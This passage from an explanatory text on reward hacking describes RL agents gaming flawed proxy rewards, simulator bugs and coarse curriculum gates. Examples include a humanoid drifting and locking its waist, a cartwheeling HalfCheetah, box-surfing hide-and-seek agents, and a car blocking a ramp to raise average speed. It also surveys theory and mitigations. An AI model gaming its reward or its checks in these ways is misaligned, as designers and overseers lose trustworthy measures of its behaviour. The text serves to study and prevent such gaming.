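The loopholes described so far came from a badly chosen measure or a missing rule. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports several in a training set-up that follows standard practice. The robot is a simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall and weighing 69 kilograms, and its policy controls ten leg joints and the waist. Bora trained it with PPO in four stages, adding faster walking, rapid arm movements and finally a leg lift. Training took 13,500 updates and about 14 hours on a laptop.

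Bora works alone, used a single random seed and never ran the policy on a physical robot. The simulated robot's mass is calculated from its design files as if its parts were solid, and its joint strength doesn't match that of the intended motors. Another seed or a real robot could change the measurements, but not the algebra that explains them.

The reward for matching a commanded speed used the same bell-shaped kernel as Rudin and colleagues, exp(−error² / 0.25). When the commanded speed was zero, the robot crept forward. At that command, a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still receives 85% of the full reward for this term.

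The proof that the robot should drift takes a few lines. Let v be the drift speed, and let g(v) be everything else about drifting that affects the return. For example, stepping slightly forward may be easier than balancing on the spot. The robot's total is

f(v) = exp(−v² / σ²) + g(v)

and its slope is

f′(v) = −(2v / σ²) · exp(−v² / σ²) + g′(v)

At v = 0 the first part is zero because it contains a factor of v, so only g′(0) remains. If drifting helps with balance even a little, that slope is positive, and the robot earns more by drifting slowly than by standing still.

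Adding a linear penalty of λ · |v| changes the slope at zero to g′(0) − λ. Standing still is then better than any slow drift if λ is larger than g′(0). The table compares the points lost under the kernel with σ = 0.5 and under a linear penalty with Bora's weight of 1.5.

| Drift speed (m/s) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost under the kernel | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
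| Lost under the linear penalty | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Suppose drifting makes balancing easier, and each metre per second of drift is worth 0.5 points. Under the kernel alone, the best speed is about 0.06 metres per second. Halving σ lowers that to under 0.02, but not to zero, because the kernel is still flat there. A narrower kernel also gives less guidance to a policy early in training, when its speed is far off. With the linear penalty added, the best slow speed is exactly zero.

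Bora applied the linear penalty only when the command was zero, because it would otherwise penalize walking. The measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

### A joint that no term covers

For rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on the waist joint because the settings came from a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then moved to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step of the test. The problem wasn't visible in the usual logs. The flawed policy had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 compared with 25.7), and the robot fell in fewer episodes (2.8 per cent compared with 5.3 per cent).

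The rewards aren't strictly comparable, because the corrected policy trained with different terms. Locking the waist, which gives the robot one less joint to balance, may have actually reduced falls. But the robot walked with its upper body permanently twisted, and a real motor shouldn't be pressed against its stop continuously.

If no reward term depends on a joint's angle, the angle affects the return only through side effects, such as slightly better balance. If moving the joint further in one direction always raises the return, even slightly, the best angle is at the joint's limit. A penalty of μ(q − q₀)², where q is the joint's angle and q₀ its neutral position, moves the best angle back inside the range if μ is large enough.

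If the side effects are worth 0.1 points per radian, the best angle is 0.1 / (2μ) radians from neutral. For μ = 0.05 that would be 1 radian, beyond the 45-degree limit (0.79 radians), so the joint still ends up against its stop. The best angle is 29 degrees for μ = 0.1 and about 6 degrees for μ = 0.5.

Bora advises covering every joint the policy controls with some reward term, either a penalty or a target. In the final version, a narrow kernel rewards the waist for matching a commanded angle, which is zero half the time. Covering every joint doesn't require a long reward function. The short list used by Seo and colleagues has one term for staying close to a default pose, and a term like that can cover all the joints at once.

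*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports similar problems with a four-legged robot. In earlier training attempts, its policy drove joints to their limits for a single step at a time, and the robot scraped its calves on the ground when it walked backwards. A heavy penalty at the joint limits and penalties for thigh and calf contact fixed these problems.

### A curriculum that always moved on

Many training programs use a curriculum, which raises the difficulty as the robot improves. A gate controls when this happens, usually by checking whether some average has passed a threshold. In the last stage of Bora's run, the robot had to copy an authored movement in which it lifts one leg and stands on the other. The gate raised the height of the lift whenever the average error between the robot's joint angles and the authored ones was below 0.25 radians.

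The gate raised the target lift seven times, but the robot never lifted its leg. The hip that should have raised the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), while the logged average error was 0.06 to 0.07.

The average hid the failure because it covered ten joints and the whole length of the movement. If one joint misses by e during a fraction ρ of the movement and the other nine are perfect, the average error is

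average error = ρ · e / 10

The lift takes up about 30 per cent of the movement, so a miss of 1.03 radians adds only 0.03 to the average. The hip would have to miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, to reach the threshold of 0.25, so a failure of that joint alone could not have stopped the curriculum. A rule against falling didn't help either, since a robot with both feet on the ground doesn't fall.

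The program allowed at most one increase every 42 updates or so, and the seven increases came 41 to 44 updates apart, which suggested that the gate never held the robot back. Such a gate has the same effect as no gate, so Bora recommends logging how often it holds the robot back and distrusting any curriculum in which the count is zero.

The repaired gate is based on the largest error among the joints the movement uses. It also requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing and to reach a minimum height. Thresholds can be too strict as well. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50 per cent of the swing, but at half height the authored movement kept it there for only about 30 per cent. Playing the authored movement through the simulator once before training shows whether it can meet a threshold.

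Bora's claim that learning optimises against a gate just as it does against a reward seems too strong for this case. PPO received no reward for passing the gate, so nothing trained the robot to get past it. The robot kept both feet down for other reasons, and the gate was too coarse to detect this.

### A movement the robot cannot perform

The authored leg lift was impossible to copy. A robot can stand still on one foot only if its centre of mass is above that foot, and in the authored pose it was 0.21 metres to one side. The movement had looked acceptable because every joint angle was within its limits.

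Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each improved the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot onto one foot. The copying reward was highest for the authored movement, which was impossible, and a large penalty for falling kept the robot away from it. The best remaining behaviour was the closest one that didn't end in a fall, which meant keeping both feet down. Extra reward terms can change which behaviour counts as closest, but they can't make the authored movement possible.

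Bora fixed this by leaning the supporting leg sideways and turning the ankle the other way to keep the sole flat. Each degree of lean shifts the centre of mass by 0.0095 metres, so a shift of 0.21 metres needs 22 degrees. Bora used 20 degrees, within the joint's limit of 27, which left the centre of mass 0.02 metres short of the target.

Bora also changed the program to add the authored movement to the joint targets, so the policy only supplies corrections and no longer has to discover the movement from reward. Even without corrections, the robot kept its foot clear of the ground for the whole movement. A policy that had to discover the lean from reward moved the joint responsible for it by only 1 to 3 of the 20 degrees needed.

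### Testing what the robot has learned

The leg lift also produced a false success in the training log, which showed the foot reaching 61 to 69 per cent of its target height, but the trained policy didn't lift the foot at all. PPO's exploration noise, about 40 degrees on the ankle targets compared with 6 at the hips, had tipped the foot onto its toe. This raised the foot's centre of mass, which the program counted as height.

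Running the policy with the noise switched off exposes this error, and so does measuring the force under the foot. The supposedly lifted foot was carrying about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight of about 680 newtons. Bora now counts height only while the force is below 1 newton, a condition that random twitching rarely meets. Averaging over more training episodes would not have helped, since they all contained the same noise.

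The timing of a test can also make its results misleading. Bora pushed a group of simulated robots sideways and counted how many fell. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88 per cent, while a push four times as strong from the same side knocked over only 50 per cent. The robots had all started together and the push came after the same delay, so it hit each one at the same point in its stride. Testing more robots would only have measured the fall rate at that point more precisely.

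When Bora gave each robot its push at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than a full stride, stronger pushes felled more robots, as one would expect:

| Strength of the push (m/s) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that fell while walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Robots that fell while standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

These figures pool pushes from four directions, which can hide a weakness in one of them. An earlier version of the test reported the strongest push that every robot withstood from at least one direction, but 38 per cent of the robots fell when pushed equally hard from another direction. To support a claim that the robot withstands pushes from any direction, the test has to report results for the worst one.

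The task metric needs the same test conditions every time, but a curriculum can change them without anyone noticing. Bora's saved files held the network but not the curriculum's settings, so when a new training stage began, the speed range dropped from 1.7 metres per second back to 1.0 and the average terrain level fell from 5.6 to 3.5. The new conditions were easier, so the logs from before and after were not a fair comparison. Bora now saves the settings with the network and compares stages only on one fixed set of commands and terrain.

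Watching the robot is the most general check because the designer doesn't have to guess the loophole in advance. Krcah's jump scores looked like a breakthrough until he watched the creatures. Dharna and colleagues give another example from the strategy game StarCraft II, where researchers saw rewards rising and thought their agents were learning to fight. The agents had instead learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them, where the game's built-in computer player took over and won the battles.

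Return alone would not have separated these cases from real success. Heess and colleagues found that only some of the differences between their humanoids' gaits came with differences in final return. The hand-written controllers that hop backwards or rock in place on HumanoidBench also score well on the task metric, so checking a second metric alongside return isn't always enough.

A program can flag which of thousands of robots are worth watching. It can easily detect a joint angle that never varies, as happened with Bora's waist angle, or a knee or hip that carries weight. According to Bora, the checks need no extra training, only one trial run of each authored movement at each difficulty level, a replay of each result without noise, and random timing in the push test.

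## Loopholes in the simulated physics

Even with a faithful reward and careful episode rules, the physics engine can still have loopholes. A real robot gains speed only when something outside it, usually the ground, pushes it, and its motors have to supply the energy. A physics engine only approximates these laws. If an error gives the body a little extra push, training can settle on a movement that repeatedly triggers the error.

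### Errors that add energy

The engine advances the simulation in small steps, 0.002 seconds long for the Hopper. At each one it adds up the forces on the body, works out the accelerations and updates the velocities and positions. The simplest update rule, explicit Euler, is

new velocity = v + h · a

new position = q + h · v

where h is the length of the step, q the position, v the velocity and a the acceleration. The rule treats velocity and acceleration as constant for the whole step, so it responds late whenever a limb changes direction.

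Suppose a limb swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. Its acceleration is then −ω²q, where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second, and its energy is proportional to v² + ω²q². Putting the new velocity and position into that expression gives

new energy = (1 + h²ω²) · old energy

Every time step adds energy, and fast swings gain far more than slow ones. The table shows the factor by which the energy grows in one second without damping.

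| Swings per second | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.002 s | 1.08 | 1.37 | 7.2 | about 2,500 |
| Steps of 0.001 s | 1.04 | 1.17 | 2.7 | 51 |

At one swing per second, a little damping in the joints would hide the error. At ten, the error dominates the motion.

Sims had this problem when he bred creatures to swim. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement. Some creatures then evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The system Sims published used a more accurate method that adjusts the time step based on an estimate of its error.

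MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler. According to the *Computation* chapter of its manual, even the basic method calculates the new velocity first and uses it to update the position. For a simple swing and a short step, this stops the steady growth in the table, but harder cases still go wrong. The manual's example of a complicated pendulum quickly becomes unstable under two of the available methods, including the one the developers recommend for most models. It keeps its energy well under a method called RK4, which does about four times as much computing per step.

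### Contacts that push back too hard

No known method can quickly calculate friction between perfectly hard bodies in the worst case. MuJoCo instead lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart. Its developers consider this soft contact no worse an approximation to reality than hard contact, because real materials also deform. They acknowledge that friction may remove less energy than it should, and that a foot can start to slip only if it also moves slightly away from the floor, but they describe both effects as small.

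Overlap between the foot and the floor matters more when the time step is long. A foot coming down at 1 metre per second travels 2 millimetres in a time step of 0.002 seconds and 2 centimetres in one of 0.02 seconds. If the engine detects the floor only at the end of the time step, the foot is already below the surface and has lost no speed. The engine then pushes it out as a compressed spring would.

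The energy in a spring is ½kd², where k is the stiffness and d the depth. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the foot can gain up to 0.04 joules without doing any work at a depth of 2 millimetres, and up to 4 joules at 2 centimetres. A time step ten times as long, which lets the foot sink ten times as deep, can therefore add a hundred times as much energy. Four joules would lift a one-kilogram body about 40 centimetres.

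Lehman and colleagues recount how Nick Cheney's team evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. In response, the team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose the step length.

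Sims also had a contact problem when he bred creatures to jump. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, a bug in the collision code threw it into the air.

A walker made by the programmer Code Bullet in 2019 folded its legs into a W shape, hooked them together and slid along the ground on its side. On a real floor, friction would stop the slide unless something kept pushing the walker forward. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the slide to a simulator bug, though they don't identify which calculation was wrong. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the physics, usually one the designer didn't realize they were making. A program that manages real traffic could fail in the same way if its designer assumed that the road network's software had no bugs.

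### Motors that respond instantly

In the simplest motor model, torque is proportional to the command, responds instantly and doesn't depend on speed. Real motors take time to build up torque and produce less of it as they turn faster.

If a policy reverses a joint's torque at every Hopper step (every 0.008 seconds), an ideal motor still delivers full torque in each direction. A motor with a lag of 0.03 seconds (the time it takes to cover 63 per cent of a change) reaches only 13 per cent of full torque before the next reversal. The four-legged robot that learned to vibrate its legs in Xing and colleagues' experiment would probably lose much of its thrust on such motors.

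Mechanical power is torque times speed, so a motor without a speed limit has no power limit either. A torque of 20 newton-metres delivers 200 watts at 10 radians per second and 2,000 watts at 100. MuJoCo's motor formula has a term that reduces torque as speed rises, but the designer has to measure or guess its value.

Hide-and-seek agents trained at OpenAI exploited a different simplification, in which the program moved them by applying a force directly to their bodies. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million episodes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million. Later, the seekers used a ramp to get on top of a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were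 on the ground, whereas a person standing on a box has nothing outside it to push against.

The hiders also found a fault in the contact calculation. When they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies that emerged.

A walking robot with motors only in its joints can't surf like this. Each joint motor pushes two body parts in opposite directions, so the motors can't push the body as a whole unless it is touching something. The loophole would return if a designer added a helping force on the torso, for example to hold the robot up early in training.

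### The HalfCheetah that broke the simulator

In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used search programs to find better settings for an existing algorithm, PETS, and got a new gait. PETS trains neural networks to predict what the robot's body will do next, then tries out many sequences of commands on these networks and uses the most promising one. Experts usually choose its many settings, such as the learning rate and how far ahead it plans, by hand.

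The HalfCheetah's reward was its forward speed. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled continuously, which was much faster than running. In the best search, the top five agents reached an average return of about 50,000, while agents that ran typically ended around 10,000. An episode has 1,000 steps, so a return of 50,000 means an average speed of about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. In a separate comparison, agents trained with automatically chosen settings reached about ten times the return of agents trained with the expert's settings.

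Some runs became so fast that the simulator's numbers overflowed. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which MuJoCo warned, 40.42 seconds into the episode, that the simulation had become unstable. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a group's results once a third of its agents had failed this way.

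The cartwheel developed from stumbling. An agent that falls over loses reward at first, but it can later turn the fall into a roll. One search method returned to earlier settings whenever an agent's performance dropped sharply, so it kept replacing the agents that stumbled. None of its agents learned to cartwheel. They all learned to run fast, which was the gait the designers had wanted but only a local optimum of the reward.

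Zhang and colleagues call the unlimited speed a bug in the environment, but the cartwheel was also possible because the reward covers speed and effort but not posture, and no rule ends a HalfCheetah episode after a fall. A rule against turning upside down would have prevented the cartwheel without any change to the simulator. It would not have limited the speed of the motors, so another gait might have exploited them.

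### Remedies inside the simulator

The most direct remedy is to correct the faulty calculation. Shorter time steps reduce most of these errors, but halving the step roughly doubles the computing time. MuJoCo's developers describe step length as perhaps the most important setting. In September 2026 they added a method that solves for contact forces and movement together, which keeps stiff springs and joint controllers stable at much longer steps. The method also adds damping, which increases with step length. This damping removes energy, so it doesn't propel the robot, but a policy can come to rely on damping that a real floor won't provide. The developers describe the method as new and subject to change.

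Researchers also tend to patch a loophole only after an agent has exploited it. The hide-and-seek researchers closed one loophole, and the agents went on to find others. Replacing the physics equations with a neural network doesn't prevent such exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained entirely inside a network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, a trick that would not have worked in the real game.

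Dense rewards often include a penalty on abrupt commands, which directly discourages twitching. For a command that swings smoothly between fixed limits, the squared change per step grows roughly with the square of the frequency, so the penalty is about 25 times as large at five swings a second as at one. The energy that explicit Euler adds grows in the same way, so the penalty is largest where the error is largest. However, the penalty also discourages the abrupt movements a robot sometimes needs to catch itself after a push. It does little against loopholes that work with smooth commands, such as surfing on a box.

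Randomising the physics makes some simulator errors harder to exploit reliably. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as the robot's mass, the floor's friction and the delay before a command takes effect. The policy then has to do well on average over all the draws.

Suppose a sliding gait earns 100 points at certain values of friction and 20 points at any other, while walking earns 60 everywhere. If friction is fixed at a value that suits sliding, sliding earns more. If friction is instead drawn uniformly from a range, and those values make up only a tenth of it, sliding averages 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 points and walking earns more. Sliding would earn more again if it worked over more than half the range.

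Randomising a physical parameter removes only the loopholes that depend on it. Explicit Euler integration adds energy to a fast-swinging limb whatever its mass, so randomising the mass doesn't close that loophole. The range of values also matters. A policy trained to cope with very slippery floors may walk cautiously on every floor, while a narrow range may exclude the real robot's values.

*DR-SAC* (2025) tests a related idea, distributionally robust training, which prepares a policy for the worst physics within a set distance of the training physics instead of the average. The researchers trained HalfCheetah policies on stored data, then changed the stiffness and damping of the leg joints. When they changed the front joints' stiffness by 80 per cent, the robust policy did up to 10 per cent better than one from the standard algorithm. They had tried three values for the distance and kept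 the best. The test was done only in simulation, so it shows that the policy tolerates a changed body but doesn't measure transfer to a physical robot.

Van Marum and colleagues retrained Digit without changing the reward, and the real robot became steadier. But they changed several training conditions at once, so it's unclear how much each one helped.

### Better motor models and tests on real robots

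A designer can make the simulated motors more accurate by sending known commands to the real ones, recording their response and fitting the simulated lag and torque limits to the recordings. This removes the reward for trembling gaits without adding a penalty that would also slow useful movements. The method requires laboratory work on each type of motor, and the fit may become less accurate as the motors heat up or wear.

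Testing on hardware exposes any gait that depends on a simulator error, but it also risks damaging the robot, so designers usually train humanoids in simulation first. Even the fast method that Bohlinger and Peters tested in simulation involved hundreds of falls.

Physical tests can have loopholes too. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to wire up a real circuit that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna. It amplified signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to pass a test lasting two milliseconds. Likewise, a robot could pass a walking test on one smooth floor but depend on that floor to walk.

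Some developers consider the reward a smaller obstacle than the gap between simulated and real hardware. Menlo's *Reward Design*, part of the documentation for its humanoid robot Asimov, states that changing the reward alone did not produce a walking policy that worked on the real legs. Menlo succeeded only after it brought the simulation's motor model, its timing and the information the policy receives closer to the hardware. Menlo warns against rewarding behaviour that needs sensors the robot doesn't have or forces that build up faster than its motors allow.

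This is one developer's report, and the chapter gives no fall rates and no comparison that changes one factor at a time. Menlo also started from reward terms developed by other humanoid projects, so many of the reward problems may already have been solved. Rudin and colleagues, by contrast, had to tune their reward weights before they could move from simulation to real four-legged robots.

Menlo's final reward has 13 terms, several of which protect the hardware or suit its limits. One penalises forces on the feet above about 350 newtons. Another penalises abrupt changes in the commands, and its weight is as large as the starting weight for matching the commanded speed. The tolerances for joint angles are tightest at the ankles because the real ankles have a limited range.

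## What happens when a flawed reward is optimised harder

Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah learned to cartwheel only after search programs had tuned its training settings, even though the reward stayed the same. A designer who sees a good gait after a short run therefore can't assume that the robot will keep it with a longer run, a larger network or a better algorithm.

### When two rewards disagree

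Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the proxy with a true reward, which scores exactly what the designer wants. Write J for a policy's average return. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

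If distance is the true reward, the Humanoid's default reward is hackable, because standing still earns 5,000 points while running 9 metres before falling earns 1,750.

A reward can sometimes leave things out safely. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values it less. The omitted items must not together outweigh any item that the reward includes. A walking reward based only on speed fails this condition badly, since it omits posture, foot contact and smoothness, which matter far more to most designers than a little extra speed.

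### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues then show that unhackability is rarely a useful goal when choosing a proxy. They prove that if the agent may follow any stochastic policy, meaning that it can choose its commands with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

Some numbers show why. Take the Humanoid's speed reward, ignore the two small costs, and cut the alive bonus from 5 points a step to 0.5:

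| Behaviour | Distance | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Walks at 1 m/s for the whole episode | 15 m | 1,750 |
| Runs at 3 m/s, falls at step 200 | 9 m | 850 |
| Stands still | 0 m | 500 |
| Walks in 40 per cent of attempts, stands in the rest | 6 m on average | 1,000 on average |

The smaller bonus doesn't repair the reward, although the first three behaviours now come out in the same order by return and by distance. A robot that walks in 40 per cent of its attempts still earns 150 points more than the runner and covers 3 metres less. Reducing the bonus further doesn't help, because for any bonus above zero, a robot that walks in slightly under 60 per cent of its attempts earns more than the runner and covers less ground. The two measures agree only when there is no bonus, and the return is then just the distance times a constant.

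The general proof uses a similar idea. A policy's return adds up the rewards for each command in each situation, weighted by how often the policy gives that command there. Small changes in the policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction the physics allows. Unless the two rewards rank policies identically, some small shift raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

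Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies avoids the problem because there are gaps between the listed policies. If the bonus in the table is 0.9375 points, the runner and the standing robot tie at 937.5, and the reward doesn't reverse the order of any of the three pure behaviours. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy of this kind exists for any finite list with at least two policies that visit situations differently. They gradually change the true reward toward one that would reverse some pair, and stop when two policies tie.

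The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies close to the best, or only policies that rarely act at random, since both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. Training a walking robot adjusts thousands of numbers by small amounts, so a finite list of policies is a poor description of what the robot can learn.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many situations and commands, and it does not show how likely or serious a reversal is. A proxy counts as hackable even if no learner would ever find the policies it misorders, or if those policies differ by only a millimetre. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They advise limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before using it.

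### Larger networks and longer training

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether learners find these reversals in practice. In its four environments, agents controlled a few cars in highway traffic, set lockdown rules in a simulated COVID epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient and flew a plane in an Atari game. None of the environments involved a walking robot.

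The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies. Some weighted the right quantities wrongly. Others used a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time, and one measured traffic speed only near where cars merge. The researchers then made the learners more capable, mainly by making their networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. They also tried longer training, finer control and better observations.

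As agents became more capable, the true return fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them. In the clearest case, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks beyond a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

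More capability didn't always do harm. In one Atari game, the proxy reward was for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better and scored higher on both rewards, although some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without flying. Wang and colleagues' Humanoid also improved with deeper networks, though it learned without a designed reward.

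The true return could drop even when the proxy and the true reward were highly correlated. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 attempts per policy, early in training and again when the proxy return was highest. It was positive in nearly every case and usually fell during training, but it often stayed high even where the true return had dropped.

Because the abrupt changes came with little warning, the researchers also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors measured how far a policy's commands differed from those of a trusted policy, usually a small network, in the same situations. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Across five tasks, the three detectors scored between 45 and 89 per cent, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least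 one task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, which one researcher had labelled good or bad.

### A correlation that breaks

Under the strict definition, almost every proxy is hackable, so it can't distinguish a sensible reward from a careless one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from how designers choose proxies, which is to imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a quantity that correlates with success under it. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive as they usually do.

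One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and commands that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy may be badly wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches, and harder optimisation tends to take the learner there. For a robot that already walks, forward speed is a good proxy over ordinary strides, but that correlation doesn't show whether speed is a good proxy when the robot is lying on its torso.

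Both definitions require a true reward to be chosen first, and that choice can be arbitrary. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and treatment cost as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed these roles, making health the true reward and cost part of the proxy. A policy that spends more on insulin to keep the patient healthier could therefore count as hacking in the first study and as success in the second.

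The second definition leads to a remedy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true return, which gives this training objective:

maximise J_proxy(π) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

Here J is the average discounted reward per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in how often they produce each combination of situation and command. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's steps, minus 1.

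Suppose r is 0.9, and the new policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a crouch that the base policy uses 0.1 per cent of the time. If nothing else changes, √χ² is about 3.1 and the penalty is about 1.4σ. The theorem guarantees a higher true return only if the average proxy reward per step rises by more than that. If the base policy never uses the crouch, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

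Chatbot training commonly uses a simpler penalty, which compares only the probabilities that the two policies give to actions. In a longer task, small differences in actions can add up. A robot that leans slightly further at every step soon falls, although each action was close to the usual one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

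They tested both kinds of penalty on traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, on a chatbot trained with a learned model of human ratings, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The grid's proxy reward also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true return over five runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato grid |
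|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on commands | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and commands | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the learner ended up performing far worse than the base policy in every task. The penalty on situations and commands prevented this in all of them. It also closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11 per cent in the epidemic task. The two penalties are the same for the chatbot because each answer counts as a single step.

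These figures use the weight that gave the best true return for each kind of penalty, but a designer wouldn't know the true return. The formula for λ depends on r, which the designer doesn't know either. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the least favourable reward that has correlation r with the proxy. With the proxy scaled to σ = 1, their penalty has the weight √(1 − r²)/r. At r = 0.9 this is 0.48, close to the original formula's 0.44, but at r = 0.5 it is 1.73, compared with 0.87. They also subtract the square of the average proxy reward from χ², which makes the penalty smaller for policies with a high average proxy reward. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original method, but a designer still has to supply r.

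### Planted bonuses on the Ant and the HalfCheetah

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) studied reward hacking in simulated legged robots. They gave the Ant a false bonus whenever it hit the ground hard while moving forward, as if the impact had overloaded its motion sensor. The HalfCheetah received one when it moved fast with its front tip low, as if an optical speed sensor had failed. The true return excluded both bonuses. TD3, the learner that Reda and colleagues used, pursued the bonuses at the expense of the true return.

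Their remedy screens new experience before the learner trains on it:

1. A network learns to predict the reward, beginning with data from random commands, which rarely trigger the bonus.
2. When the actual reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the program copies the learner twice. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it.
3. It runs both copies in the simulator and scores them with the current reward predictor and estimate of future reward.
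4. If the copy that used the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience.

Over ten runs on each body, the screened learner did about as well as one trained on the true reward, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with TD3 alone. It's less clear how much the screening contributed, because an unscreened learner using a reward predictor frozen after its initial training matched the true-reward learner in five of the seven tasks. In one Ant run without screening, however, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

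The method depends on the early data being free of the loophole. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it might not stop the boat that circled for targets, because the predictor could learn that targets are worth points. The method would probably not help with a Humanoid that stands still either, since even random commands earn the alive bonus until the robot falls. It is better suited to rare faults, such as a broken sensor, than to a badly weighted reward.

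They also question whether the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues can work when the best policy is far from the base policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy is a cautious walk that earns 1 point a step, while a proper run earns 2 and a slide on the torso earns 2.6. The run is at distance 2 from the walk and the slide is at distance 3, and the penalty is λ times the distance. The run scores higher than the walk only if λ is below 0.5, and higher than the slide only if λ is above 0.6, so no value of λ makes the run score highest. If the slide were at distance 4, any λ between 0.3 and 0.5 would work.

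Opryshko and colleagues looked for a workable weight in four small grid worlds, with ten runs in each. With the χ² penalty and policies that acted at random 5 per cent of the time, a workable weight existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 per cent of runs in the four worlds. They computed this from finished policies without training any with the penalty, so any failure to find a weight reflects the objective, not training. They didn't repeat the test on the Ant or the HalfCheetah. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar objection for language models, that such penalties limit the total gain without separating real progress from hacking.

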